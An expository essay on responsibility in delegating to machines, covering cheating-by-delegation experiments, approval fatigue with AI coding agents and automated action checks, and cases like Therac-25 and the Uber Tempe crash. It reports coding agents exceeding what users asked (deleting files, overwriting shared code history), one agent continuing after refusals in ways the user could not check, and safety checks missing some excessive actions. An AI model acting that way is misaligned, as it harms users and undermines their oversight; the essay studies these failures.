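Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule for lying feels this discomfort in full, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid it by leaving the details to the machine. In *Tempted to cheat*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the researchers, Zoe Rahwan compares the first case to telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form, and the second to telling them to "minimize my tax burden" while looking the other way.

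The researchers inferred this cost from people cheating more when they had less to spell out, rather than measuring it. They asked participants afterwards how guilty and how responsible they felt, but could not clearly interpret the answers. The methods also differed in more than vagueness. For example, filling in six rules takes more effort than moving a dial, and only the dial described its settings in words.

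Participants may have taken the dial for an ordinary setting and not thought they were asking for anything wrong, since "maximize profit" sounds respectable, especially in a paid experiment. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with a dial that went from "not prioritize profit at all" to "fully prioritize profit". The results therefore didn't depend on the word "accuracy", but the new labels didn't mention lying either.

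Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) addressed the objection more directly in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*. They gave 788 people the same game and the same seven-position dial. Half saw the original labels, and half saw "maximize honesty" at one end and "maximize cheating" at the other. Half of each group also got a preview, a table of ten sample rolls showing what the program would report at whichever position they tried.

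The preview did not reduce cheating. People who had it tried 7.5 positions on average, compared with 2.8 among those without it, but their average final position was almost the same (4.28 against 4.09, where 7 was maximum cheating). The new labels reduced cheating, lowering the average position from 4.80 to 3.56. The share of people who chose complete honesty rose from 11% to 30%, and the share who chose maximum cheating fell from 31% to 20%.

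The objection was therefore partly right, because a respectable label accounted for some of the cheating. But the result also supports the moral explanation. The payoffs and the program were identical under both sets of labels, so people who cared only about money had no reason to choose differently. It is unclear what the label changed. It may have made people feel a moral discomfort that "profit" had let them avoid. Or, without any evasion, people may not have realised that the experimenters regarded high settings as cheating until the label made this clear. Even when the setting was labelled as cheating, a fifth of the participants chose the maximum.

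Example data can also weaken responsibility because they often come from many people. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, varied how much each person's choices contributed to training an algorithm. People chose more selfishly when the training data came from many participants. If a hundred operators at the dam contribute equally to next year's training logs, each may likewise feel that leaving the siren off once will have no effect on what the software learns.

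### Sharing ten dollars through an AI

Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, studied a case in which the AI did much less than in the dice game, where the program did the lying. Each participant divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. If they did, the AI carried out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. Involving it made the experiment take much longer, yet about 35% of participants did so, and they gave significantly less money than the others.

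In another version, Tontrup and Sprigman replaced ChatGPT with a plain computer program that followed the same steps, to separate the effect of seeing the AI as a responsible agent from the effect of just having a machine between giver and receiver. They also asked who was responsible for the transfer, and people who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to have involved it.

People chose whether to involve the AI, so the smaller gifts alone don't show that the AI caused them. People who already meant to give little may have been more likely to involve it. However, participants with more generous dispositions, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve the AI, which counts against that explanation. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that these participants had the most to gain because selfishness bothers them more. The link with attributed responsibility is harder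 to interpret. People may have used the AI because they thought it could bear responsibility, or they may have come to think so because it suited them.

These participants seem to have sought out an AI as cover, whereas Köbis's participants were no more willing to delegate when the interface gave them more cover. But Tontrup and Sprigman offered a conversational AI that people could regard as a partner in the decision. Köbis's participants were offered a simple program that reports dice, which is harder to regard as a partner.

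Delegation can sometimes make people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people cooperated more when they acted through artificial agents in a game in which members of a group must contribute to avoid a shared loss. Someone who cheats at dice gains at once, but someone who holds back in this game risks a loss for the whole group, themselves included. People who have to settle on a plan in advance may therefore choose a more cooperative one. The dam resembles the dice game when a manager gains by skipping the siren. On most nights, though, an operator gains nothing by flooding anybody, and the danger of a vague instruction is that she fails to think of the campers.

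### Feeling like the cause and judging oneself the cause

In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) ran two online experiments on whether people feel responsible for what follows from their instructions, which is a separate question from whether they use instructions to cheat. Their main measure was intentional binding, the disputed sign of agency that the autopilot experiment also used.

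In the first experiment, which analyzed data from 35 people, participants pressed a key and heard a beep, then a synthetic voice said a direction and a square moved that way. Participants underestimated the time between their key press and the beep, showed no reliable error for the time between the beep and the voice, and overestimated the time between the voice and the movement. The researchers suspected that the beep had interfered and that participants did not care where the square moved.

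In the second experiment, which analysed data from 47 people, the voice answered the key press directly, and a ghost replaced the square, winning or losing ten points depending on whether it moved left or right. In some rounds participants pressed the left or right arrow key and the computer carried out the instruction. In others they could only press the space bar, and the computer picked a direction at random. This time the researchers found binding between the key press and the computer's voice, but again found none between the voice and the ghost's movement. Neither result depended on whether the participant had chosen the direction.

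After every eighteen rounds, the researchers also asked participants how far they felt they had caused the ghost to move. People who had used the arrow keys mostly said they had caused it, while people who had used the space bar mostly said they had not, even when the ghost had won points. Didion and colleagues conclude that people do not instinctively feel they cause the final result of an instruction, but can judge that they did if the instruction was specific.

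The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than for the second. The researchers calculated each timing error relative to the typical error for gaps of that length. When they compare only two gaps this way, one almost has to come out shorter than typical and the other longer, so the figures show that the gaps differed but not that the second involved no binding. In the first experiment, at least, the uncorrected errors followed a similar pattern. The second gap also began with the computer's voice rather than the participant's own movement, which by itself would weaken binding. Nobody timed the whole interval from the key press to the ghost's movement.

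Still, the pattern resembles what happens between people. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Pfister and colleagues in which a leader pressed a button and a follower had to respond by pressing another. The leader showed binding for the follower's action but not for its effect. Caspar and colleagues later found that people experienced less agency over an outcome when they ordered someone else to produce it than when they produced it themselves.

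The participants' judgements of causation were accurate, since the arrow keys determined where the ghost went and the space bar did not. But the space bar is an imperfect stand-in for a vague instruction. A manager who turns a dial to "speed" makes a release without warning more likely, whereas pressing the space bar had no effect on the ghost's direction. The researchers also could not test whether people admit causing a bad result with a specific command, because participants with a choice steered the ghost towards the points 99% of the time. People may be much more willing to say they caused a gain of ten points than a flood.

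### Asking for a plainer instruction

Didion and colleagues recommend that designers give people a reason to reflect on their responsibility when they instruct a computer, and propose doing this with "friction", a small deliberate obstacle. Together with the dice experiments, this suggests that an interface should require people to be specific about anything that could wrong somebody else, and give them a moment to consider what they have asked for.

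Requiring explicit rules for everything would be a mistake. People set goals because they can't list every situation in advance, and a rulebook for the dam gates would eventually fail to cover one. A designer can leave most of the means to the software and single out the few steps that protect other people. Turning the dial to "speed" would then make the software open the gates sooner or wider but never skip the siren. A manager who wanted to skip the siren would have to ask for that separately and explicitly. This adds almost no work for honest users, though it depends on the designer having thought of the siren.

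Plain labels are cheaper still, and Engelmann and colleagues showed that they work, at least in a game played for pennies. Their usefulness depends on whether the designer knows beforehand which settings are wrong. This is easy to know in a dice game, but at the dam, safety sometimes requires choosing "speed". Few companies will print "maximize cheating" on their own product. Nils Köbis says in the interview that users may give five stars to an AI that helps them cheat without feeling bad about it, so a firm that adds moral friction risks losing customers to one that does not.

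A system that takes ordinary language can restate an instruction before acting on it. In reply to "get it down by six, whatever it takes", the console might display "Open both gates at 03:00 without the siren. People on the gravel bar would have no warning." The failure of Engelmann's preview suggests that a manager who is tempted to cut corners needs the second sentence, since a table of gate angles would leave her as comfortable as the table of dice left the participants. Either sentence might be enough for an operator who merely forgot the campers, because she only needs to be reminded of them.

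Waiting for the user's answer causes delay. If the question comes at three in the morning, a user who wanted to hand over the job and go to bed has to be awake to answer it, and in an emergency the wait could endanger the dam. Designers can avoid much of this by having the system ask her when she gives the instruction. On Monday, when she types "hold the lake at 142 metres", she has time to read that heavy rain would mean releases at night and to decide what should happen to anyone on the river.

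Putting more effort into an instruction may also make people feel more attached to the result. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that people who wrote longer instructions to an AI felt more ownership of the stories it produced. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of eight people using creative tools, reports that features that asked clarifying questions or helped refine the request got higher ratings for authorship than features based on visual displays. People were probably glad to call the work in these studies their own, so the findings are weak evidence that a longer instruction would make anyone accept blame.

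Köbis and colleagues also recommend that people always be able to do the task themselves, perhaps by default. In their language experiments, participants tried both delegating the task and doing it themselves, and 74% said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. For small jobs, an interface that forces delegation is therefore inconvenient for most people as well as risky. This preference would not justify adjusting spillway gates by hand all week, but a manual release might be reasonable when people are in the river bed.

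In the interview, Köbis calls for limits on vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and law enforcement, and for logs of what people delegate. Rahwan points out that a log entry reading "maximize my profit" does not show whether the user meant it innocently. A log that also included the restated plan and the user's reply would be better evidence of what she knew. A company could also use that log to blame her, so it should record how long she had to read the plan and whether she could have changed it.

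## Repeated requests for approval

When a console restates a plan and asks the operator to approve it, her reply shows what she knew only if she read the plan. If the console asks for her approval forty times a night, it is doubtful that she read each plan.

In principle, an approval prompt divides the work sensibly between the software and the user. The software proposes an action, and the user inspects it and refuses if something is wrong. Because she could have refused, she is responsible for the result. But she can also approve a request without inspecting it. She still has the power to refuse, so this is not a pseudo-choice, but she lacks the knowledge that responsibility usually requires. Whether her ignorance is her own fault depends partly on whether anyone could reasonably expect her to read the fortieth request.

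The best evidence comes from AI coding agents, which take a request in ordinary language and then edit files and run commands on the programmer's own computer. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, for a long time asked for approval by default before changing a file or running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic still told users on its security page that they were "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval".

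### Approving almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts asking for their approval. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably routine. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

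OpenAI noticed the same habit among people using its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users inside the company allowed every command that began with "python". Frequent prompts can therefore protect a user less than occasional ones would, because she gets rid of them.

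Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To test how well users catch a dangerous command, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run in either case.

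Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. A separate AI model that automatically checks each proposed action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Testers and model together would have stopped 943, only six more than the model alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it placed the commands at random, and people who reach their fiftieth prompt may differ from those who don't. Fatigue also cannot explain why roughly five in six testers approved the command early on. A designer who only halves the number of prompts will probably gain little.

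The study has other limits. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, and an engineer looking after her employer's database may read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product against commands it described as clearly dangerous, and a company may well choose examples that its own check recognises. Anthropic reported whether testers stopped the command, but not how responsible they felt. Unlike the students whom Skitka held accountable, the testers apparently did not expect to justify their decisions.

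### Commands without their consequences

Even a user who reads every prompt may not learn what she needs to know. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, 158 of which described confirmed harm. Users' review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information to judge the action (some reports involved both).

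A trivial request can produce an unreadable approval prompt. When a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file, the prompt contained a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the change, and then searched for both the old and new words. It also let the user approve later uses of the same editing command without seeing them. Short commands can be just as opaque. A request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is inside.

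People who post about lost files are not a random sample, so we can't use these reports to estimate how often agents cause damage. Among the reports, users were the least common of the three sources of trouble. The software around the AI model, including its filters and permission rules, contributed to the problems in 218 reports, and the model's own mistakes contributed in 168.

A dam console that asked "Set gate 2 to 14 degrees?" would have the same weakness, since the question does not mention the river.

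Some evidence suggests that plainer prompts help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in everyday words and specified the data, recipient or amount involved. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones.

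That is far better than 13.6%, but the two studies differed in more than wording. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts and should have refused more than a third of them, so they had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command among many ordinary ones.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting people review effects instead of commands. Their system holds an agent's changes to files in a separate area until the user reviews them and decides whether to keep them. On 112 routine tasks, it reduced interruptions without lowering the agents' success rate. But a later review cannot undo some actions, such as reading a password, so the system asks before an agent opens sensitive files. Releasing water from a dam also needs a decision beforehand.

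### Careful people who still click

Developers' accounts suggest that carelessness doesn't fully explain why people approve actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

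Wu and colleagues point out that approving an action is different from reviewing code. A code reviewer has a finished text she can return to, while an approver has to predict the effects of an action that has not happened yet, often in the middle of other work. Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, perhaps because the lists gave them something concrete to check.

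Of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after controlling for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical or medical harm also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from a single survey, so they cannot show that awareness makes developers careless, and approving a familiar command without much study may be sensible. Still, the results give designers little reason to expect much from another warning about risk.

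Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and said this defeated the purpose of working faster. Another had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so alike.

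Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of a settled preference. This matters because a designer might train a system to predict what a user would allow from what she has allowed before. If she clicked "yes" a hundred times so she could go home, the system's predictions will be based on her impatience instead of her judgement.

A refusal can also achieve less than the user expects. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued working. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that users be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, an operator who refuses to open gate 1 because people are on the gravel bar would not want the program to open gate 2 instead.

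### Why people push back on plans

Claude Code users rejected only 3% of requests to approve single actions, but 39% of plans. The agent writes a plan before it changes anything, describing how it would do the whole job.

Part of the difference probably comes from what the user can see. According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and lists of changes are the most informative things that agents present for approval. The most common prompts, which show a raw command on a single line, are among the least informative. The user also knows better than anyone else what she wants, so she can see from a plan that an agent has misunderstood her, even if she cannot predict what a command will do.

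This fits the reasons developers gave Wu and colleagues for interrupting an agent. They said the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Rejecting a plan is also easier than refusing a single command halfway through a job, when the user has to work out what should happen instead. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the option for refusing a plan as "No, keep planning", after which the user explains what to change. Many of the 39% may therefore have been requests for improvements from people who were broadly happy.

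The figures show that people engage with plans, but not that they would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic's study does not test this because it planted the dangerous text in a command. A plan could include "tidy up old files" without mentioning that the files belong to somebody else. Still, designers have good reason to ask users to decide on the overall approach before the work begins.

### Handing the decision to an automated check

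Anthropic responded to its findings by making the automated check the default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions started in "auto mode", and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The check either lets an action run or blocks it. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

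OpenAI had introduced a similar reviewer for Codex in April. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside the company. Of these, 720 would have required a person's approval under the old system. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven, and three cases ended with a question to the user.

There is a good case for this change. If users stop only one dangerous command in seven, asking them to approve each one is largely a formality that leaves them nominally responsible for things they didn't notice. The check performed equally well however long the session lasted. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the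 mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

The study also compared the check with the prompts as Anthropic designed them. It did not test prompts that described the consequences more clearly, so the result does not show that human approval must fail this badly.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports a test of an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The check let 17% through. Anthropic concedes that relying on the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who would otherwise review every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

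The check also moves a decision from the user to the designer. Its quick first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of excessive ones. Adding a slower second stage reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic had to decide how much extra risk to accept for fewer interruptions. Users can add their own rules and exceptions, but most will presumably keep the balance the company chose.

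Yan also tested whether users could make this decision by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for whether the agent could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the requests came, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% among people who had no rules and decided on each action individually. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the matter, but the experiment cannot show this because they saw only the requests that their rules left for them to decide.

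### Who answers for an action that slips through

Suppose the check allows an agent to delete a company's customer records. If the user asked for that, she is responsible, because the check only allowed what she wanted. If the agent decided on it alone and she never saw the command, she had neither the knowledge nor a real opportunity to refuse. Anthropic, the designer, had more of both. It wrote the default rules, chose how to balance interrupting users against missing dangerous actions, and knew from its own tests that some of those actions would get through.

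The designer can reply that the user still chose to use the agent and could have switched to approving actions herself. This reply is fair if she is an engineer who leaves auto mode on while changing a live system, despite advice not to. She is then like John, who threw away the instruction booklet before pressing the button. The reply is weaker if she just started work in the default mode. Claude Code displays a notice the first time this happens, but one notice is little reason to say that she accepted the risk.

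The hardest cases involve a vague instruction. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to shared code), the check treated this as permission for a command that overwrites the code's shared history. A colleague given the same instruction would probably have asked before doing anything so drastic. Unlike the dice players who turned a dial towards profit, the user gained nothing from being vague. Most of the blame for the misreading therefore seems to belong to the designer, unless the user had reason to know how the check would interpret the instruction.

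An organisation that deploys the agent also shares responsibility, since it can turn off auto mode or forbid particular actions for all its staff. It may be the only party able to reconstruct what happened.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% of developers worried about being held responsible for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. The finding concerns the code they accept rather than the commands they approve, but it suggests that people can expect blame without feeling in control.

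By late November 2026, Anthropic's security page described the check as reviewing actions "instead of you", and the sentence making users responsible for reviewing commands seems to have been removed. Taking over the review does not mean accepting blame for its mistakes, however. Deciding who is to blame after an accident will require a record of what the agent did and what the check allowed, but only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said that they logged or audited their agents' actions.

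## What designers owe to users and to the people affected

When an automated check lets a coding agent delete a company's customer records, the user who never saw the command has a good excuse. Her excuse does not by itself make a case against the company that designed the check. That takes a separate argument, and most writers on the subject rely on some version of this one:

1. Designers choose the interface and could have chosen differently.
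2. They can foresee, at least roughly, how it will affect what users notice, decide and feel answerable for.
3. Users cannot easily see these effects or undo them.
4. When the effects lead to mistakes, other people often suffer the harm.
5. Anyone who shapes another person's ability to act well in such circumstances owes reasonable care to her and to the people she could harm.

Designers therefore owe reasonable care to users and to the people affected. Whether the first four statements hold depends on the product. The fifth is a moral principle that we already accept elsewhere. For example, a pharmacist who labels a bottle owes care to the parent, who can't test the pills, and to the child who will swallow them.

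The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek describes how designers make such choices even when they don't think of them as moral. They anticipate how people will use a product and build instructions into it, for which Verbeek (2016) borrows the term "scripts". For example, a car may not start until the driver fastens the belt, and road engineers use speed bumps to slow drivers down. Brey (1998), in *The Politics of Computer Systems and the Ethics of Design*, compares design features to laws, since both constrain what people can do, and argues that whoever arranges them must not needlessly restrict people's autonomy. The comparison is useful partly for showing how the two differ. Citizens can read a law and campaign against it, but a dam operator may never learn that another version of her console has a camera.

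Designers can foresee some effects better than others, depending on the evidence. Since the 1990s, experimenters have found that busy people follow wrong advice from a computer, so no company can now claim to be surprised when its customers do. But nobody could fairly expect the company to predict how much a computed gate setting will weaken an operator's sense of agency, because psychologists still disagree about how to measure that sense.

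The people harmed are often not users. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning ask designers to identify both direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. The campers on the gravel bar are indirect stakeholders. They signed nothing, so no contract between the console's maker and the dam's owner can waive what the maker owes them.

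### Can the computer take the blame?

A 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics* (2007), argues that a computer can't be responsible for what it does, so it can't take over any of its designers' responsibility. If a falling boulder kills a hiker, nobody is responsible if the ground shifted, but someone who pushed the boulder, wanting the hiker dead and knowing what would happen, is. Responsibility therefore requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Friedman and Kahn use John Searle's Chinese Room to argue that a program only matches symbols and so has no intentions, at least in computers "as we can conceive of them today".

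The case for holding designers responsible doesn't depend on Searle's argument, which critics disputed at the time and which is easier to dispute now that computers plan and converse fluently. In *Computing and Accountability* (1994), which Weckert also reprints, Helen Nissenbaum warned against waiting to settle who is accountable until we know whether computers really decide or think. A hospital that knowingly hires a careless doctor is to blame for hiring him, even though the doctor is a moral agent too.

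The more durable part of Friedman and Kahn's paper describes two ways an interface can confuse people about who is acting. It can reduce the user's role to mechanical steps whose purpose she barely understands, so that she stops thinking of herself as an agent. Or it can seem to be an agent itself. In a simulated nuclear accident, plant operators expected an advisory program to know that the cooling system had failed, although nobody had given it that information and the operators had been told its limits. Novices who were taught that a text editor was like a secretary assumed that it could tell text from commands.

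These examples suggest that people overestimate what a humanlike machine knows. That is reason enough for caution, because an operator who thinks the program has already checked the river won't check it herself. The examples don't establish that people blame humanlike machines, and Friedman's later interviews with students gave that idea little support.

Friedman and Kahn preferred interfaces in which the user acts directly on things. A user who drags a file onto a picture of a bin, for example, knows that she threw it away. A gate slider has the same advantage, but one person can't operate sliders for forty dams. Where people must delegate, Friedman and Kahn wanted future users to help design the system, as hospital nurses had done with their record-keeping software. They hoped that this would lead users to see themselves as responsible for the system, but gave no evidence that it does.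 Involving users also leaves out other people the system affects, such as the campers, unless they are invited too.

### How accountability gets lost

Nissenbaum valued accountability because people who will have to answer for a harm try hardest to prevent it. Her two conditions for blame were that the person's conduct was a significant cause of the harm and that the person was at fault, whether through intent, recklessness or carelessness. Each of her four barriers to accountability, which she returned to in 1996, makes one of these conditions seem unmet.

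When many people build a system, the people who caused the harm may not be the ones who made the bad decision. When everyone regards software errors as inevitable, no particular error seems to be anyone's fault. Nissenbaum responds by comparing two engineering disasters. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge followed the best knowledge of their day, and analysts tend not to blame them for its collapse. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger despite known weaknesses in its seals, and critics do blame NASA. To tell blameworthy failures from blameless ones, a profession needs an agreed standard of care.

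It is easy to blame the computer because it is often the nearest cause, but so is the bullet in a shooting, and nobody excuses the gunman for that reason. The last barrier is that software companies claimed every right of ownership while their licences assigned the "entire risk" to customers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisited the list and argued that machine learning adds new difficulties to each barrier.

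### Letting users meet their own obligations

In a 1994 paper, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven asked what happens to a user who has to rely on a system she can't check. She depends on the system if her only good reason to believe its output is that the system probably produced it on good grounds. Van den Hoven calls her "epistemically enslaved" if she also can't see how the system works, has little time, may run into errors and can't question it. If she rejects the output, she takes a moral risk that she can't justify at that moment. For example, a police officer whose computer lists a car as stolen can hardly help believing it.

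Van den Hoven counts the crew of the Vincennes among these users, but the example fits less well. The crew misread data that their system had recorded correctly, and deferring more to those data would have saved the plane.

From this analysis he derives two duties. Users should accept the output of such a system only after looking for reasons to trust it, with effort proportional to the harm a wrong output could do. Designers must not make this impossible. In a later abstract, *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven calls the general idea "meta-task responsibility", a duty to ensure that one can carry out one's other duties. The user has to act on it before an emergency. For example, a dam operator should find out in advance whether the lake gauge ever sticks, and the designer should give her a way to do so.

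A colleague objected that if thousands of lives are at stake, a proportionate search would be so costly that nobody could introduce the system. Van den Hoven agreed and thought this explained the hesitation over computerised flight controls in airliners. Airlines have since flown such aircraft for decades with a good safety record. The rule therefore needs amending, because people also die when an organisation keeps an older, less safe system.

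*How to be a responsible slave* (2009) develops two objections to van den Hoven's claim that dependent users aren't morally responsible. The designer's duty holds whichever side is right. If dependent users lose their responsibility, designers shouldn't make them dependent without need. If they keep it, a designer who leaves them no way to check the system exposes them to deserved blame for a failure that the designer made likely. The duty also extends beyond control rooms. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Bharosa and van den Hoven, 2022) uses a framework of this kind to assess an automated system for government decisions.

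### What the Therac-25 hid

The Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, is a well-documented case of an interface that made responsible use nearly impossible. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had built earlier models with hardware interlocks that prevented dangerous settings. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the company decided not to duplicate all of these interlocks in the new model and relied more on software, which one programmer had written over several years. Investigators later found related software faults in the older Therac-20, where the interlocks had kept them from injuring anyone.

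AECL's 1983 safety analysis explicitly left out software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion and gave no justification for the figure.

The operator worked at a terminal outside the treatment room. When something went wrong, the screen often displayed only "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. *The Operator Interface*, a supplement to Leveson and Turner's article, quotes a US Food and Drug Administration memorandum which found that the operator's manual did not explain the codes and that nothing in the materials suggested danger to patients. For less serious faults, the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 such faults on some days, all attributed to doses that were too low.

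In March 1986, a radiation therapy machine operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The screen showed the corrected settings, but the software had not fully applied the change. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation. She pressed "P", and the beam struck him again. He died months later. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) reports that the same message appeared when the machine overdosed a second patient in Tyler three weeks later, and that the manuals did not mention it.

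Operators had also learned to disbelieve evidence of harm. One testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. When the first victim, a woman in Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", the technician replied that it wasn't possible.

AECL had far more opportunity to know. In June 1985 the Georgia clinic's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an unspread electron beam, and the company's engineers said no. In July a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, reported an overdose. AECL blamed a switch, modified it and told users the machine was now safer. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspected overdose the following January, AECL answered that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred. It gave Tyler the same assurance in March, five months after the Georgia patient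 sued. Each clinic knew about its own accident, but only the company could compare them. Tyler's physicist, Fritz Hager, traced the fault himself after the second overdose there.

Leveson and Turner said they did not wish to criticise anyone and warned against attributing an accident to a single cause. Nissenbaum thought they should have gone further, because their own evidence of poor testing and slow responses was a good start on assigning blame. She also found negligence in at least two of the clinics, one of which had let its patient monitors stop working. Several people can still be at fault for an accident that has many causes.

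In 1987 AECL announced changes that included a circuit to cut the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as protection against many kinds of hardware and software failure. It would have made the cryptic messages much less dangerous. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that designers of medical devices, aircraft and weapons still often replace hardware backups with software.

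### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve, not its position. Much of the early blame nevertheless fell on the operators.

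The crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder test of the idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. A safety operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and made no allowance for pedestrians outside a crossing. Once it detected the emergency, it delayed braking for a second, which Uber had programmed it to do to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The operator got an audible alert about a fifth of a second before the crash.

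The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and repeatedly looking down. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. Uber had recently reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

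Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The driver deserved some blame, since she had real control of the car and neglected a plain duty. Elish's idea still applies to how the blame was divided. Uber had her do a monotonous job alone, with almost no alerts, and relied on her attention as its main safeguard, although psychologists had warned for decades that people do such jobs badly. The NTSB faulted several parties, but only the driver was prosecuted.

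### Is there a responsibility gap?

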